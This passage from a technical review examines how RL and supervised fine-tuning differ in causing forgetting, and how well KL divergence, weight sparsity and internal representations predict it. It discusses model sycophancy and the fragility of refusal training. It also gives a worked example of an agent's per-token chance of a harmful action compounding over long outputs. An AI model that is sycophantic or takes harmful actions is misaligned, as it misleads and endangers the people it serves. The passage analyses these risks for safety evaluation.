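If divergence governs forgetting, supervised fine-tuning should forget least when its labels keep the divergence as small as possible. Suppose the original network, shown a 4, gives each even digit a probability of 16% and each odd digit 4%. A new network that always answers 0 has a divergence of log(1/0.16), or 1.83 nats, from the original. One that drops the odd digits and gives each even digit 20% has a divergence of log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, the lowest possible for a network that is always right. (These figures are for KL(new‖original), because KL(original‖new) is infinite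 when the new network completely rules out an answer that the original allowed.)

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a model on labels drawn from what they call the oracle, the always-correct distribution closest to the base model. This model forgot even less than one trained with RL. Supervised fine-tuning on an RL-trained model's answers matched RL, so the answers a model learns to give seem to matter more than the training algorithm.

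RL tends to find nearby solutions because it trains on the model's own answers. On the chemistry task, sampling the model's answers and training only on the correct ones caused about as little forgetting as full RL. SimPO, which trains on fixed pairs of good and bad answers, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with a right-or-wrong reward, a standard form of RL converges to the always-correct model closest to the original. But the proof assumes a family of models whose geometry neural networks generally lack. It also measures closeness by KL(new‖original), while the best predictor of forgetting was KL(original‖new). *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) gives a corresponding result for KL(original‖new), comparing models with the same success rate.

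### Does reinforcement learning change only a few weights?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that RL may preserve old skills because it updates so few weights. In the published models they examined, RL had left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning had left only 6% to 15% unchanged. When they repeated two training runs and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they ended with nearly the same models.

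They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by at most 0.00001. If each of a billion weights moved by that amount, they would count none of them as changed, even though the model would have moved a distance of 0.32, farther than in the gentlest Alpaca fine-tuning in the earlier table of update lengths.

Rounding hides further changes. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that a step smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size is lost in rounding, and that practical learning rates for RL keep most steps below that limit. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training with 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically but the updates were no longer sparse.

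*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the count with a test that adjusts to the size of each weight. RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. Raising the learning rate made most of the RL sparsity disappear, but Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding is not the whole explanation, because their training software adds up small changes at higher precision, so repeated changes in one direction should eventually become visible. Five RL runs from the same model, on different data, also tended to change the same weights. In one layer the overlap was about 0.58, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. Rotating the weights without changing the model's outputs removed this effect, so which weights change depends partly on how the weights happen to represent the function.

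The optimizer and the length of training also affect how many weights change. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that plain gradient descent gives much sparser RL updates than AdamW, probably because AdamW enlarges small steps that rounding would otherwise erase. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that sparsity falls as RL continues. A count of changed weights therefore depends on number formats and training settings as well as on what the model learned.

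Mukherjee and colleagues' explanation for the sparsity fits the work on divergence fairly well. They found that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left about 90% of its weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. Training on answers the model was already likely to give seems to change both its weights and its outputs less.

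### Where divergence predicts poorly

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin et al., 2026) also found that RL causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and its tests of old skills included two safety datasets. Training Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge questions with supervised fine-tuning raised its score on the task by 11.1 percentage points but lowered its scores on other tests by an average of 38.5 points. RL raised the task score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tests.

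But the correlation between KL(original‖new) and forgetting was only 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation. In the detailed figures they report, for two small models on three tasks each, RL had the smallest divergence and the smallest loss of old skills in all six cases. They also compared two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, one on a larger model's answers and one on the original model's own correct answers. In four of the six cases, the kind with the larger divergence forgot less. Divergence therefore distinguished RL from supervised fine-tuning but didn't help in choosing between the two supervised methods.

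In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) trained two chat models on new documents and compared the average divergence per token with the loss of math and instruction-following skills. All four correlations were positive for invented news articles (0.22 to 0.54), but three of the four were negative for biomedical texts, the lowest being −0.55. Each correlation is based on only six models, so its absolute value would have to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. The study is too small to refute the earlier result, but it gives developers little reason to rely on that result in this setting.

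Padmanabhan and colleagues found that, for some purposes, a better predictor of the damage from fine-tuning is how much each skill had improved between the base model and its chat version. Skills that had improved more were damaged more, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. Developers also teach models to refuse harmful requests mainly while turning the base model into the chat version, so refusals may be similarly fragile, though the study did not test them.

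### Rewriting or reweighting internal structure

Two models can give similar outputs and still compute them differently. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, measured this for two unwanted behaviors, sycophancy and getting stuck in repetition. In Llama-3.1-8B, they picked out the neurons whose activity best revealed each behavior, 92 for sycophancy and 26 for repetition. They then compared the main directions in which this activity varied before and after training. An overlap of 1 means the directions are the same, and an overlap near 0 means they are nearly perpendicular.

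The average overlap with the original model was 0.745 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.939 after DPO, the preference method described earlier. Running DPO after supervised fine-tuning did not restore the original directions. Wang and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning tends to rewrite a model's internal structure, while reward optimization mostly changes how often or how strongly the model uses the structure it already has.

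This conclusion is broader than the evidence, because DPO was the only reward method in their controlled experiments. DPO may also have preserved more structure because it changed behavior less. On one of the paper's behavior scores, models trained toward and away from sycophancy scored 0.370 and 0.342 with DPO, compared with 0.886 and 0.442 with supervised fine-tuning. The result is also hard to reconcile with the finding of Shenfeld and colleagues that SimPO, a close relative of DPO, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

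Other studies do support a difference between supervised fine-tuning and RL proper. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, where 1 means the representations are arranged the same way. Accuracy on the new task was similar. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning also disrupted a model's internal circuits more than RL did, and suggests that this disruption may help explain forgetting that divergence alone does not predict.

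Preserved structure is not always good for safety. If training makes a model less sycophantic but leaves the underlying structure in place, later training may bring the sycophancy back more easily. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

### From one token to a long answer

Even a strict limit on divergence can permit a large change in behavior if it applies to each token separately. For a whole answer of T tokens, the chain rule gives

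KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ E[KL(P(yₜ | earlier tokens) ‖ Q(yₜ | earlier tokens))],

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T and E averages over earlier tokens written by P. If the divergence is at most 0.001 nats at every token, the total can still grow in proportion to the length of the answer. Pinsker's inequality turns this total into a limit on how much the probability of any event can change.

| Length of answer | Largest total divergence | Largest change in any probability |
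|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.1 nats | 0.22 |
| 1,000 tokens | 1 nat | 0.71 |
| 10,000 tokens | 10 nats | No limit (the formula gives 2.24) |

A small KL divergence per token can allow a large change in behavior over a long output, so the problem is not just a weakness of Pinsker's inequality. Suppose an AI agent has a one-in-a-million chance of starting a harmful action at each token, and an update raises this to one in a thousand. KL(original‖new) is just under 0.001 nats per token, but over 10,000 tokens, the chance of at least one harmful action rises from 1% to 99.995%. For Pinsker's inequality to guarantee that no probability changes by more than one percentage point over that length, the KL divergence would have to be at most 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats per token.

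In this example, KL(new‖original) is about 0.0059 nats per token, six times as large as KL(original‖new), because it gives more weight to things the new model does often and the original did rarely. This makes it more sensitive to new misbehavior of this kind, although KL(original‖new) was the better predictor of lost skills.

A model can accumulate a large total divergence just by wording its answers differently, so a large total does not mean that anything important has changed. In one of Chen and colleagues' RL runs, on arithmetic puzzles, the divergence was 70.6 nats, presumably added up over whole answers, yet the model's average performance on other skills did not fall.

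### What each measure needs

| | Weight measures | Output measures |
|---|---|---|
| What they need | Both sets of weights | Prompts, sampled answers and both models' probabilities |
| Cost | One pass through the weights for simple distances, much more for Fisher weighting | Running both models on every sampled answer |
| What they leave out | What the change does to behavior | Prompts outside the sample and responses to further training |

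An average over prompts can also hide a severe change on rare ones, and divergence measured on math prompts doesn't limit how much refusals could have changed. The correlations Shenfeld and colleagues found suggest that divergence on a new task can be a useful warning about other skills, but a developer who cares about harmful requests should measure divergence on those requests.

The choice of texts also matters when developers use divergence as a penalty during training. In Padmanabhan and colleagues' experiments with news articles, Qwen2.5-7B's instruction-following score fell from 80.7% to 65.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 69.8% with a KL penalty. Llama-3.1-8B scored lower with the penalty (64.9%) than without it (68.1%). Penalties seem to work better when training also includes texts that represent the model's earlier training, a method called replay. *The Effectiveness of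 Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined the two and reduced forgetting more than sevenfold, with no loss of learning on the new task. A developer who no longer has the original data may be able to use text generated by the model instead. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a KL penalty on replayed text gave the least forgetting, whether the text was real or model-generated.

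However, a penalty only discourages change, whereas a developer can enforce a limit on weights exactly. The certified boxes described earlier also limit outputs, but they don't yet work for a whole language model. For a single finished update, measuring outputs directly is usually the better test, although a sample of outputs may not be enough to establish the model's disposition.
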